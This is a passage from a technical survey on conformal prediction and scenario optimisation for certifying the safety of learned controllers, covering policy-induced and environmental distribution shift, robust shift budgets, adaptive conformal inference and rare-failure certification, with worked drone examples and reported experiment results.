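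When κ is below one third, the margin converges to a value equal to the error threshold of its own controller, apart from sampling errors. If κ is 1 or more and the threshold exceeds the current margin, the inequality has no solution and the repair gives no new margin, which is better than a false guarantee. This happens in the example with the reversed input, where κ is at least 2.

### The price of the allowance

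The constant K grows exponentially with the length of the run. Suppose L_x and L_π are 0.5, L_u and L_r are 1, and the two limits for the model error are only 0.1. These are mild values, and Λ is then 1 per second:

| Length of the run | κ |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.36 |
| 2 seconds | 1.06 |
| 5 seconds | 22 |
| 10 seconds | 3,304 |

With these values, runs must be shorter than about 1.95 seconds for the update to have a solution every time the threshold rises. Changing the controller may have a much smaller effect than the formula implies, because the formula assumes that two nearby runs keep moving apart, while feedback often brings them back together.

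The engineer also has to know the Lipschitz constants of the true dynamics. The conformal margin was meant to remove the need for a known limit on the model error, but the repair requires a limit on how quickly that error changes. This limit may be easier to justify for a smooth physical system, but it is still an assumption, and it fails at a sudden contact, such as when one of the drone's legs touches the ground. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest estimating K from calibration data, which adds the chance of a wrong estimate to β.

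The guarantee covers one episode at a time. A team that fixes the number of episodes in advance and deploys only the last controller needs only the last guarantee. But if the team wants every controller to respect its risk level, the union bound adds together each episode's chance of a false bound. With β = 0.05 and 20 episodes, the sum reaches 1, so the union bound gives no joint assurance.

### Experiments with the repair

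The three experiments all took place in simulation. In the main one, a robot had to cross a maze of 17 circular obstacles in runs of 12 seconds. The model assumed that the robot moves exactly as commanded. Near the obstacles, the simulated truth turned the commanded velocity by 10 to 32 degrees, so faster commands produced larger errors. Each of the 20 episodes used 200 runs for calibration and 500 for evaluation, with ε = 0.1 and β = 0.05. The last episode gave these results:

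| Margin | Final value of r | Runs with the error within r | Runs without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 26.2% |
| Calibrated once | 2.246 | 66.8% | 100% |
| Recalibrated without an allowance | 2.336 | 87.2% | 100% |
| Recalibrated with the allowance | 2.380 | 99.8% | 100% |

Calibrating once fell far short of the 90 per cent target for the model error, which confirms that policy-induced shift can invalidate a conformal bound even when the model is not contrived. But the error bound is only a means to safety, and none of the three controllers with a margin collided. The barrier condition allows for an error that pushes the robot straight at an obstacle. An error above r is harmful only if it points that way while the robot is close.

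The comparison between the last two rows is weaker evidence than it appears. Once the margin settles, both update rules set it equal to the latest threshold, so the allowance has no further effect and the two margins should agree. The difference between 2.336 and 2.380 could come from sampling noise, because the rule with the allowance takes larger steps up than down. The two thresholds may also have been set differently. The cautious threshold formula also accounts for part of the 99.8 per cent. With 200 runs, it selects the 198th smallest error, although the exact binomial calculation allows the 188th.

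The value of κ deserves similar caution. The team set it to 0.3 as a parameter of the experiment and did not derive it from Lipschitz constants. The formula for K would give several hundred for this maze, even if the true dynamics did not depend on position, because the nominal controller's gain of 0.6 makes e^(ΛT) about 1,340 over 12 seconds. The reported margins suggest a far smaller value. The threshold was about 2.25 when the margin was 2.75, and about 2.38 once the margin had settled at that same value. That is a change of roughly 0.36 per unit of margin, slightly more than 0.3, though sampling noise could explain the difference. The experiment therefore supports the method as a practical rule more than it supports the formal guarantee.

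On the inverted pendulum, which Hsu and Tsukamoto used for their own test, one calibration was enough. The three margins differed by less than 0.002, the errors stayed within them in 98 to 100 per cent of runs, and every run was stable. Without a margin, only 36 per cent of runs were stable. The new controller evidently did not take the pendulum into states with much larger errors.

The third experiment used a quadcopter that had to fly between columns to a goal. A larger margin made the drone stop abruptly as it approached a column, which increased the model error. With the initial margin of 2, the drone tried to go around the whole course. A single recalibration reduced the margin to 0.671, but the drone still got stuck on the way. Here policy-induced shift made the calibrated margin too large instead of too small, which kept the drone from reaching the goal. Further updates reduced the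 margin until the drone could pass through safely.

### Testing the final controller

An engineer can also remove the circularity by freezing the new controller and recalibrating on fresh runs of it. Calibration and deployment then use the same controller, so the ordinary guarantees apply. If the new error threshold is no larger than the margin built into the controller, the barrier argument certifies the controller.

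A simpler option is to ignore the model error and count collisions. In the maze, 500 runs without a collision show that V is below 0.6 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. This holds with a margin for each of the three controllers, including the one whose error bound failed in a third of its runs. The bound on V is also far below the 10 per cent failure rate for which the repair was designed. In the example with the reversed input, this test would reject the controller after a single run and accept the one with r = 0.

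The same reasoning applies to the benchmarks of Hsu and Tsukamoto, who simulated 30 pendulum runs from random starting states. Thirty successes limit V to 9.5 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, just below their target of 10 per cent. This bound requires no assumption about how the controller was produced.

A fresh test provides no guarantee until the new controller has already flown, and those flights may be the dangerous ones. The repair by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues bounds the next controller's risk before its first run. It also needs fresh runs, but only of the controller the engineer has already accepted. It does not protect the first controller in the sequence, which need not be safe. A team with a good simulator therefore has little reason to prefer the repair to a fresh test, but a team that can fly only on hardware may have a strong reason if it can justify a small κ.

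### Limiting how far the policy may move

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses calibration to decide how much a new policy may differ from an old one known to be safe. The policies choose actions at random, with probabilities that the engineer can compute. The method caps the new policy's probability of each action at c times the old policy's probability, then rescales the capped probabilities to sum to one.

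Suppose a safe drone controller makes a fast approach in 10 per cent of landings and a slow one in the rest, while a controller optimised for speed makes a fast approach in 80 per cent. The cap c produces policies between the two:

| Cap c | Share of fast approaches | Failure rate V |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% | 2.9% |
| 1 | 33% | 7.3% |
| 2 | 50% | 10.5% |
| 8 | 80% | 16.2% |

The last column assumes that fast approaches fail 20 per cent of the time and slow ones 1 per cent. The engineer does not know these rates but can estimate V for each cap from the safe controller's landings. With c = 1, the drone makes fast approaches 3.3 times as often as before, so each recorded fast approach gets a weight of 3.3 and each slow one a weight of 0.74. The method raises c step by step and stops before the estimate, adjusted for the unseen next landing, exceeds ε.

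This addresses the circularity directly, because the engineer knows exactly how each candidate changes the choice of actions. The choice of c still depends on the data, so the guarantee has an extra term. For a pass-or-fail requirement with ε = 0.1, the average failure rate is at most 0.1 plus 0.9 times the average relative change in c when one calibration sample is replaced. If that change is 5 per cent, the bound is 14.5 per cent. The theorem also assumes exact weights, which the practical algorithm only approximates.

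Two of the experiments tested control of the policy, one in selecting training data and the other in designing artificial sequences that mimic problems in molecular engineering. A third, on medical question answering, used a related method to calibrate a filter. In the sequence task, more than 80 per cent of the proposals became infeasible without the cap. The cap could keep the infeasible share near a chosen limit, and moderate limits slightly improved the best designs because fewer evaluations were wasted.

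None of these tasks involves a physical feedback loop, and extending the method to one is difficult. A barrier-function controller is normally deterministic. If a new controller chooses a different input from the old one in the same state, the old controller's data contain no examples of that choice, and reweighting cannot supply them. Even if the inputs are random, the ratios multiply over a rollout. A ratio of 1.1 at each of 100 steps becomes about 13,800, so a few recorded runs could determine the entire estimate. The method is better suited to a controller that makes a few discrete choices, such as the type of approach, than to one that adjusts four rotors a hundred times a second.

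The controller can also change the data by influencing other people. Lindemann and colleagues assumed that pedestrians do not react to the car. *Robust Conformal Prediction for Adaptive Motion Planning Among Interactive Agents* (Prashar, 2024) drops this assumption for a self-driving car among other vehicles. The method detects when another vehicle departs from the behaviour in the training data, estimates the size of the shift, and enlarges the prediction region to cover all distributions within that distance of the training distribution. Prashar reports that the car drove more safely and less cautiously in a traffic simulator, but the guarantee depends on how accurately the shift is estimated.

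### Calibrating a quantity that changes less

An engineer can choose a score that the controller hardly affects instead of correcting for the shift. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to build a reachable set from recorded trajectories. The first calibrates directly on the recorded states. The second predicts each trajectory from its starting state and inputs, then calibrates the prediction error.

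For a linear system, this difference is the sum of the accumulated effect of random noise, which has the same distribution under every controller, and the effect of model error, which depends on the controller. A more accurate model therefore makes the score less sensitive to the choice of controller.

Huang and colleagues compute all the states that the model predicts for any permitted starting state and input, then enlarge this set by the calibrated threshold q. Under a new controller that respects the input limits, the predicted states stay inside the set as it was before enlargement. If the model error never contributes more than ρ to the score, raising the threshold to q + 2ρ makes the guarantee valid for every such controller. One ρ covers the difference between the recorded scores and the effect of noise alone, and the other covers the model error under the new controller.

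They tested this on a simulated linear system with five state variables over five steps. The target was 95 per cent coverage, and they calibrated on 100 trajectories with random inputs. The table gives the percentage of new trajectories that stayed inside each set:

| Change after calibration | Prediction errors | States, using the model | States, without a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.00 | 98.2 | 97.7 |
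| Starts at the corners of the permitted region | 99.98 | 62.1 | 73.8 |
| New feedback controller | 100.00 | 97.0 | 83.0 |
| Corner starts with constant extreme inputs | 100.00 | 66.7 | 11.3 |

The sets calibrated on prediction errors had about six times the volume of the others, which partly explains their high coverage. A more direct test is how often the prediction error itself stayed within its threshold. This share was between 97.7 and 98.1 per cent in all four cases, which is strong evidence that the scores hardly shifted.

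However, the experiment did not use the 2ρ correction, and estimating ρ from data remains future work. The result also depends on a good linear model. In a non-linear system, the effect of noise can depend on the path. The non-linear system in their tests had no control input, so the tests could not cover a change of controller there. In the example with the reversed input, which has no noise, the prediction errors come entirely from the model and change completely with the controller.

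### When scenario design avoids the circle

Whether a scenario program has this problem depends on what the engineer samples, even though the program always chooses the controller after seeing the data. In the ten-thrust plan, each scenario is a sequence of gusts. The thrusts do not affect the wind, so the guarantee holds whichever thrusts the engineer picks.

The circularity returns if the scenarios are model errors recorded in flight. These errors depend on the states the drone visited and the inputs its controller applied, so changing the controller changes the distribution of the next scenario. The proof then fails at the same step as when the drone moves to a ship's deck. Huang and colleagues note the same limitation for reachable sets built with scenario optimisation.

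The example with the reversed input confirms this. Choosing the smallest r that covers every recorded error is a scenario program with one variable. With many calibration runs, r approaches 1.39, and the resulting controller leaves the safe set in every run, as the conformal one does.

An engineer can often avoid the problem by sampling something the controller does not affect, such as wind records or unknown physical parameters like the drone's mass. Complete error functions drawn from a posterior, as in the work of Lefringhausen and colleagues, also qualify because each one specifies the error for every state and input, including those that only the new controller would visit. The engineer then relies on the prior instead of on exchangeable flights.

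Starting states also qualify. In the example with the reversed input, they are the only source of randomness, so the engineer could list 20 candidate margins in advance and run each resulting controller on the true system from the same sampled starts. With ε = 0.05 and β = 10^-6 divided among the candidates, the engineer would need 328 starts. The controller with a margin of 1.34 would fail from all of them, and the one with a margin of zero would pass. The test would take up to 6,560 runs of the true system, many of them with unsafe controllers.

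## Can the guarantee be corrected when the environment changes?

Testing a frozen controller afresh removes the shift that the controller causes, but the result covers only the conditions of the test. Suppose the team sets the drone's touchdown threshold from 200 summer landings. By winter the wind is stronger, the motors have worn, and new users send the drone to the pad at busier times. The controller caused none of these changes, but fewer than 90 per cent of landings may now fall within the threshold.

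If an engineer knows how the mix of conditions has changed, they can reweight the old samples. If they know only how large the change could be, they can raise the threshold to cover it. If they know neither, they can still adjust the threshold after each error.

### Reweighting the old samples

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, deal with a change in how often each input occurs. The distribution of outcomes for any given input must stay the same. If the input is the wind speed, winter may bring more windy days, but landings at a given wind speed must go as they did in summer. The correction has four steps:

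1. Give each calibration landing the weight w(x) = p_new(x)/p_old(x), where p_new and p_old are the densities of its wind speed x in winter and in summer.
2. Give the next landing its own weight, and treat its unknown score as infinite.
3. Divide every weight by the total.
4. Add up the weights from the lowest score upwards, and take the score at which the sum reaches 1 − ε as the threshold.

Marginal coverage is then at least 1 − ε in winter. With equal weights, this is the ordinary split procedure.

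Suppose there was strong wind during 40 of the 200 summer landings, or 20 per cent, and there will be strong wind during 60 per cent of winter landings. Each windy landing gets a weight of 3 (60/20) and each calm one a weight of 0.5 (40/80). The threshold becomes less stable because it depends mainly on a few heavily weighted landings. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is (Σw)²/Σw², which gives 100 here, so the 200 weighted landings are about as informative as 100 unweighted ones.

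If only 2 of the 200 summer landings had been windy, each would have a weight of about 60. Before a windy landing, 23 per cent of the total weight would be at infinity, so no finite threshold could guarantee 90 per cent. If there is ice in winter but none in the summer data, the ratio is infinite and the method gives no guarantee.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the correction on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. They created the shift by resampling the test data and averaged the results over 5,000 random splits. With a target of 90 per cent, ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2 per cent of cases without the shift and 82.2 per cent with it. Weighting by the true ratio restored coverage to 90.8 per cent, although coverage varied more from split to split.

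In practice the engineer has to estimate the ratio, which requires only inputs from the new environment. A winter's wind records could therefore be enough, without data from any winter landings. However, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability*, stress that coverage is correct only if the ratio is known or approximated well, which is hard when there are many input variables. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) adds that the new distribution must not depend on the calibration data, so the standard method does not cover a shift caused by a controller built from those data.

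The method also fails when the motors are worn, for a different reason. Worn motors change where the drone lands at a given wind speed, and reweighting landings recorded with new motors cannot reproduce that change.

### Weights without a known ratio

Barber and colleagues let the engineer choose fixed weights, for example larger ones for recent landings, and then bound the coverage that this loses:

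coverage ≥ 1 − ε − Σ w̃ᵢ dᵢ.

Here w̃ᵢ is the weight of landing i divided by the total weight, and dᵢ is the total variation distance between the joint distribution of all the scores and the same distribution with the new score and score i swapped. This distance is zero if the scores are exchangeable. If they are independent, it is at most twice the total variation distance between the distributions of those two scores.

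Suppose wear changes the distribution of the touchdown distance by at most 0.001 in total variation from one landing to the next. With equal weights on the last 200 landings, the bound allows coverage to fall by up to 20 percentage points. If each landing instead counts 3 per cent less than the one after it, the possible loss falls to 6.4 points, but the effective sample size drops to about 65. The engineer can restore a 90 per cent guarantee by aiming for 96.4 per cent, which puts the threshold close to the largest score. The corrected guarantee depends on the limit of 0.001, which the engineer has to justify separately.

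### A controller beyond its training data

Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Training Data*, use weights of this kind for a controller that has to enter unfamiliar states. For each planned state and input, the method gives more weight to nearby calibration samples. A second neural network predicts the shape of an ellipsoid of possible model errors at each step, and the conformal threshold sets the ellipsoid's size. Model predictive control then ensures that every trajectory these errors allow avoids obstacles. During the run, the controller adds each error it observes to the calibration set.

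The guarantee assumes that the error distribution changes gradually, so that the total variation distance between the error distributions at any two points is at most L times the distance between the points. The coverage lost at one step is then at most 2L times the weighted average distance to the calibration samples, and these losses add up over the plan. If L is 0.01 and the average distance is 2, each step can lose 4 percentage points and a 15-step plan can lose 60, which reduces a 90 per cent guarantee to 30 per cent. An allowance for departures from the planned path reduces it further.

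The assumption also fits poorly with the rest of the theory, which treats the true dynamics as deterministic. Without noise, two model errors that differ even slightly have a total variation distance of 1. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that the errors added during a run are also correlated in time and may violate the independence their analysis requires.

They tested the method in simulation, with ten runs per controller. In the second and third tests, the true dynamics changed in a region that the training data did not cover:

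| Test | No margin | Same margin everywhere | Ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, familiar region | 10 successes | 10 successes | 10 successes |
| Car, unfamiliar friction and steering | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Quadcopter, unfamiliar downward pull | 4 | no result | 8 |

One of the quadcopter's two failures with the ellipsoid was numerical and did not end in a collision. The results favour the method, but ten runs is a small sample. If the two quadcopter controllers were equally good, a difference at least this large in favour of the ellipsoid would occur by chance about 8 per cent of the time.

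The caution also kept the car farther from the obstacle in the friction test, where its closest distance averaged 1.46 metres with the ellipsoid and 1.32 metres without a margin. It also added computing time, and each 50-millisecond step of the quadcopter's model took 222 milliseconds to compute.

A separate test measured coverage when the car started in an unfamiliar region. Coverage was worst at first, when the model errors fell outside the predicted ellipsoids, and gradually recovered as the controller collected new data. The ellipsoids adapted faster when the initial calibration set was smaller, because each new observation had more influence.

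Avoiding the shift can work better than correcting for it if there is a route close to the calibration data. When Srinivasan and colleagues added a penalty for straying from that data, the car took a longer path and its average prediction error fell by almost 90 per cent.

### Raising the threshold to cover a range of distributions

Robust conformal prediction does not require the engineer to know the new distribution, only a limit on how far it can be from the old one. This limit is the shift budget, s. If it is a total variation distance, no event can become more than s more likely, and the correction is the one that Vincent and colleagues make for an imperfect simulator. The engineer aims for a failure rate of ε − s instead of ε, which means taking the score in position (n + 1)(1 − ε + s), rounded up. For 200 landings and ε = 0.1, this gives:

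| Shift budget s | Position of the threshold |
|---|---|
| 0 | 181st |
| 0.03 | 187th |
| 0.05 | 191st |
| 0.09 | 199th |
| 0.10 or more | no finite threshold |

The higher threshold protects the next landing, averaged over calibration sets, under every distribution within the budget.

Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, developed the method for a family of measures called f-divergences, which includes total variation. They also proposed ways to estimate how much future data will shift, and tested them on image recognition. The choice of measure affects the required level. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, another member of the family, averages the logarithm of the ratio between the new and old densities. A budget of 0.01 in this measure raises the required level from 90 to 93.7 per cent. Converting the same budget to total variation with the standard inequality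 would raise it to 97.1 per cent.

The Lévy–Prokhorov distance separates changes that move every score slightly from changes that affect a few landings badly. Suppose wear moves touchdown distances by up to 5 centimetres, and up to 3 per cent of winter landings can go wrong in any way. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) takes a formula from earlier work that, for 200 calibration landings, sets the threshold at the 188th smallest score plus 5 centimetres.

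### The scenario counterpart

Scenario optimisation can use the same kind of budget. Erdoğan and Iyengar's *Ambiguous Chance Constrained Problems and Robust Optimization* (2006) replaces each sampled scenario with a ball of nearby realisations, all of which the design must withstand. For the drone's thrust plan, the argument runs as follows:

1. Assume that each new gust sequence can be paired with one from the old distribution so that the two differ by at most a distance c, except in a fraction s of cases.
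2. Draw N old gust sequences and require the plan to work for every sequence within c of any of them. The requirement remains convex, so the usual scenario bound applies.
3. With confidence 1 − β, the probability that an old sequence has a neighbour on which the plan fails is at most ε′.
4. In the new environment, the plan can fail only if the paired old sequence has such a neighbour or the pair is more than c apart. V is therefore at most ε′ + s.

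Erdoğan and Iyengar use the Prohorov metric, in which one number limits both the distance and the fraction. Separate numbers make their effects easier to see. The drone's height depends linearly on the gusts, so allowing for the neighbours only raises the minimum height by a fixed amount at each step, and the program stays linear. If s is 0.02 and the engineer still wants V to be at most 5 per cent, ε′ must be 0.03. With β = 10^-6, the plan then needs 1,079 gust sequences instead of 643.

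When the only design variable is a threshold, this program adjusts it in the same two ways as the Lévy–Prokhorov formula, by taking a value from a higher position in the list and adding a fixed amount. Rahaman and colleagues cite later motion planners, published between 2019 and 2023, that also require collision constraints to hold for every distribution in a family.

### Planning with generated calibration data

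A budget large enough for all conditions can make a controller too cautious in mild ones. Rahaman and colleagues reduce the required budget by generating calibration data for current conditions. Their method passes an observed, simple indicator of the environment, such as traffic density, to a diffusion model, a type of generative neural network, which produces synthetic prediction errors for those conditions. Robust conformal prediction then has to cover only the difference between the synthetic errors and the real ones.

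They tested this in a simulated corridor with two lanes, where a vehicle had to avoid two moving obstacles. During the original calibration, the obstacles stayed in their lanes. In ten test environments they drifted towards the centre line and, in most cases, across it. The indicator was the obstacles' average sideways speed over a short initial period. The diffusion model trained on five of the environments and had to generalise to the other five. The target coverage was 90 per cent, and the study compared four thresholds:

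| Calibration data | Correction | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Original environment | none | frequent collisions without replanning |
| Synthetic | none | some collisions without replanning |
| Synthetic | budget estimated from test data | target coverage and almost no collisions in all ten environments |
| Synthetic | budget from a theoretical formula | target coverage and almost no collisions in all ten environments |

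Replanning at every step reduced collisions for the uncorrected methods too, even where their coverage fell. As in the maze of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, the system sometimes stayed safe even when the error bound no longer held. The second row shows that recreating the new conditions was not enough without also allowing for the generator's errors.

The correction requires a limit on how far any score can move, but the formula for the theoretical budget bounds a root-mean-square distance, which can be small even if a few scores move a long way. The good results therefore support this budget in these ten environments but don't prove that it is large enough. Four of the five unseen environments also lay between ones the model had trained on, so the test hardly covers conditions outside that range.

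Each planning step took less than half a second with 500 to 1,000 synthetic samples. But the simulation advanced in steps of an eighth of a second, so a real vehicle might need a faster generator or less frequent replanning.

### Adjusting the threshold after each error

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, need neither a density ratio nor a budget. Their method keeps a working level, a_t, and at step t uses the 1 − a_t quantile of past scores as the threshold. It then updates the level:

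a_(t+1) = a_t + γ(ε − err_t).

Here err_t is 1 if the new score exceeded the threshold and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, an error lowers the level by 0.009, which raises the threshold. A success raises the level by 0.001, so nine successes offset one error.

After T steps, the observed error rate satisfies

|error rate − ε| ≤ (max(a₁, 1 − a₁) + γ)/(Tγ).

The proof has three steps and involves no probability:

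1. Below a level of 0 the threshold is infinite, so no error can occur and the level rises. Above 1 every score counts as an error, so the level falls. The level therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ.
2. Adding up all the updates gives a_(T+1) = a₁ + γ(Tε − number of errors).
3. The left side has a limited range, so the number of errors cannot be far from Tε.

For γ = 0.01, T = 1,000 and a₁ = 0.1, the bound is 0.91/10 = 0.091, so the error rate after 1,000 steps is between 0.9 and 19.1 per cent. Step 2 gives a tighter upper limit of 11.1 per cent, because the level cannot fall below −0.01 and so there are at most 100 + 11 = 111 errors.

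The bound barely restricts when errors occur. Starting from a level of 0.1, the method can make 12 errors in a row before the threshold becomes infinite. If the drone updates its margin ten times a second, the margin could be too small for 1.2 seconds during a sudden gust. In an extreme case, conditions improve steadily for 890 steps without an error, and the level climbs to 0.99. A sudden change can then cause an error at each of the next 110 steps, and the average error rate over all 1,000 steps is still only 11 per cent.

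The guarantee thus covers the average over a long run, not safety at the next step. It also requires the run to continue after an error, but a drone that crashes at its first error cannot make the nine good landings that would offset it. If each step is a whole landing, the figure of 11.1 per cent applies only after 1,000 landings.

A larger step size makes the method react faster but also makes the threshold less stable. Gibbs and Candès used a step size of 0.005 to predict the volatility of share prices. Their method kept coverage, averaged over two years, close to 90 per cent through the 2008 financial crisis, while a fixed level did not. They show results for four of the twelve shares they tested, chosen because the fixed level clearly failed on them, but report that the adaptive method worked well on all twelve.

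Gibbs and Candès also proved a more local result, but in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) they concede that none of its three main assumptions, including that the size of the shift is known, is realistic in practice. Their 2022 method drops all three and bounds errors over shorter periods. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) changes how the method uses past prediction errors so that it reacts sooner, but the coverage guarantee is still a long-run average.

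### Responding to the severity of a violation

Standard adaptive inference treats a near miss and a disaster alike. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, replace err_t in the update with

err_t × (1 + b c_t),

where c_t measures the severity of any safety violation on a scale from 0 to 1, and b sets how much severity counts. In the long run, the system violates its safety requirement in at most a fraction ε of steps, and the average severity per step is at most ε/b. Both results assume that the controller can always find an input that satisfies the current margin. Wu and colleagues suggest ensuring this with a backup action such as emergency braking or hovering.

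They ran four simulated systems for 10,000 steps each, with dynamics that kept changing and objectives that pulled the system towards unsafe states. Without an adaptive margin, violations were very frequent. In one system, a car in a valley earned a better score for moving fast but had to respect limits on its speed and position. These results come from one random seed, and lower values are better in every column:

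| Method | Target ε | Steps with a violation | Average severity | Task cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10% | 5.98% | 0.00376 | −0.00206 |
| Cost-aware | 10% | 1.53% | 0.00079 | −0.00191 |
| Standard | 1% | 0.89% | 0.00023 | −0.00194 |

At the same target, the cost-aware method had about a quarter as many violations, but its task cost was about 7 per cent worse. The standard method with a target of 1 per cent did better than the cost-aware method with a target of 10 per cent in all three columns. For this system, much of the benefit seems to come from greater caution in general, which an engineer can also get by lowering the target.

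The update rule explains the caution. In this test b was 100 and γ was 0.01, so a violation of severity 0.05 lowered the level by about 0.06. The method then needed about 60 error-free steps to recover, compared with nine after an ordinary error. After the most severe violation possible, the controller would use its largest margin for roughly 900 steps.

### One assumption in exchange for another

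Each correction removes the assumption that old and new samples are exchangeable, but puts another in its place:

| Correction | What the engineer must know | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| Weights from a density ratio | the ratio, and that outcomes for a given input have not changed | the next rollout |
| Fixed weights | how far each old sample's distribution has drifted | the next rollout, less the drift |
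| Shift budget | the largest possible change | the next rollout, for any change within the budget |
| Adaptive level | the result of each step soon after it happens | the error rate over a long run |

Critics can fairly object that the new assumptions are no easier to check, and much of the support for this objection comes from the researchers who developed the methods. Gibbs and Candès point out that weighting needs a known or very accurately estimated ratio, and Rahaman and colleagues state that the size of a shift is impossible to know without prior knowledge. If an engineer chooses a shift budget because it gives a convenient threshold, the guarantee depends on an unsupported assumption about the size of the shift.

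The best reply is that a stated budget can be checked. A reviewer can compare the claim "No event becomes more than 3 percentage points more likely" with past data, and an operator can monitor whether it holds. By contrast, the assumption that winter data are exchangeable with summer data is almost certainly false, and it gives no indication of how much the error matters. Adaptive inference needs no budget, but Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Chance-constrained neural MPC under uncontrollable agents via sequential convex programming*, object that it reacts only after errors have occurred, so it responds slowly to an abrupt change.

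### Evidence for a shift budget

Wang and colleagues justify a budget by physical reasoning. They divide situations into small regions and assume that, within each region, the distribution of prediction errors changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance. The budget is this rate multiplied by the width of the region, so a rate of 0.1 per metre and a width of half a metre give a budget of 0.05. They propose estimating the rate from operating data or deriving it from physical limits on movement. They acknowledge that the assumption can fail when a small change in the situation changes the distribution sharply, for example when a pedestrian at a crossing suddenly stops giving way and steps out.

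Records of earlier changes provide more direct evidence. Suppose the team has measured how 19 past changes of season, site or airframe affected the share of landings beyond the threshold. If the next change is exchangeable with those 19, the ranking argument applies to the changes themselves, and the chance that the next effect exceeds the largest so far is at most 1 in 20. However, if about 7 per cent of landings exceed the threshold, estimating that share with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 650 landings in each environment. The argument fails for a new kind of change, such as the first winter with ice.

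The team can then check the budget during operation. Suppose the threshold covers exactly 93 per cent of summer landings and the budget is 3 percentage points, so at most 10 per cent of winter landings should exceed the threshold. If the budget is right, the chance that 31 or more of 200 winter landings exceed it is less than 1 per cent, so a count that high is strong evidence that the budget is too small. A lower count is only weak evidence that the budget is large enough, because even if the true share were 12 per cent, the count would reach 31 less than one time in ten. A team that checks after every landing must also allow for the repeated tests, or false alarms will become common.

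The team can confirm that the share is below 10 per cent only with a held-out test in winter conditions, and that test bounds the winter failure rate without a budget. A budget is therefore most useful after conditions change and before the team has enough new landings to test or recalibrate. During that time the drone also needs a safe response to an alarm, such as a slower approach that the team has already tested in stronger wind.

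## How much protection a small average failure rate gives

A certificate that V is at most 1 per cent still allows one landing in a hundred to fail, even when the guarantee is sound because the samples come from the real drone, the controller is fixed and the environment does not change. Advocates of worst-case bounds object that dangerous systems need much lower failure rates than sampling can usually certify, and that an average can hide starting states from which the drone always fails. Defenders of probabilistic bounds reply that a worst-case proof needs limits on the noise or the model error that nobody can confirm from data, and that it often leaves the controller with no permitted action.

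### The cost of certifying rare failures

The zero-failure bound requires about 6.9 million rollouts without a failure to certify ε = 10^-6 with β = 10^-3. At 20 seconds per landing, one drone would have to fly nonstop for more than four years. A single failure raises the requirement to about 9.2 million rollouts. A controller that fails once in ten million landings, ten times better than required, has just a 50 per cent chance of completing the first 6.9 million without a failure. If the engineer also uses the samples to choose the ten thrusts of the scenario program, the requirement is about 22.7 million.

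By the minimum-sample rule, a conformal threshold for ε = 10^-6 is infinite if there are fewer than 999,999 calibration samples. Even with exactly 999,999, 37 per cent of calibration sets give a threshold that new scores will exceed more often than once in a million.

Published certificates are usually far from this level. In *pacSTL*, Krasowski, Dietrich and colleagues (2025) checked whether a simulated quadrotor kept within limits on its height and speed. With 1,500 test flights and β = 10^-9, they bounded the failure probability at 2.2 per cent. The flights took about six seconds to simulate, so several million would take only hours. But the resulting bound would apply only to the simulator, and at this level even a gap of one in a million between the real and simulated failure rates would be too large.

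### Testing dangerous conditions more often

Importance sampling needs fewer runs because it tests dangerous conditions more often than they occur. Suppose that strong crosswinds affect one landing in 10,000, and that the drone fails in 1 per cent of those landings and in no others. V is then one in a million, so ordinary sampling needs about a million runs to find one failure. An engineer could instead run 10,000 simulations, half in strong crosswinds and half in the usual mix of conditions. Strong crosswinds are then about 5,000 times as common as in reality, so each failure in them counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. About 50 runs will fail, so the weighted failure rate is 50/(5,000 × 10,000), or one in a million.

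Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, turn such an estimate into a guarantee. With confidence 1 − β, V is at most

weighted failure rate + √(2s² ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1)).

Here s² is the sample variance of the weighted results and W is the largest possible weight. Taking half of the runs from the usual mix limits W to 2. A simulated braking test used a set of starting states that was safe only if the car could brake at 8 metres per second squared, but the simulated car could reach only 3. The gap between the new bound and the true failure rate shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, compared with 1/√N for a held-out test.

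This advantage disappears when failures are very rare. For ε = 10^-6, β = 10^-3 and W = 2, the last term alone requires about 35 million runs, five times as many as the zero-failure test needs. A tighter formula would reduce that number, but the drone might also fail in conditions the engineer did not think to emphasise. Ruling this out requires 6.9 million runs from the usual mix.

The large reductions in the number of runs come from knowing where failures cannot occur. If the engineer knows that strong crosswinds affect at most one landing in 10,000 and that the drone never fails without them, then showing that it fails in at most 1 per cent of landings in strong crosswinds is enough to limit its overall failure rate to one in a million. With β = 10^-3, that takes 688 runs in strong crosswinds, all without a failure.

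To calculate the weights, the engineer also has to know how likely each condition is in deployment. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) states that this information is rarely available when testing realistic autonomous systems. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) states that the method can fail when the new sampling distribution covers the original one poorly.

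### Extrapolating from the largest scores

Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025), in *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, take another route, which is to extrapolate beyond the largest recorded score. Extreme value theory shows that, for most common distributions, the part above a high threshold u has approximately the same shape, called the generalised Pareto distribution. It has a scale σ and a shape ξ, which measures how heavy the tail is. If a fraction p of the scores exceed u, the score that only a fraction ε exceed is approximately

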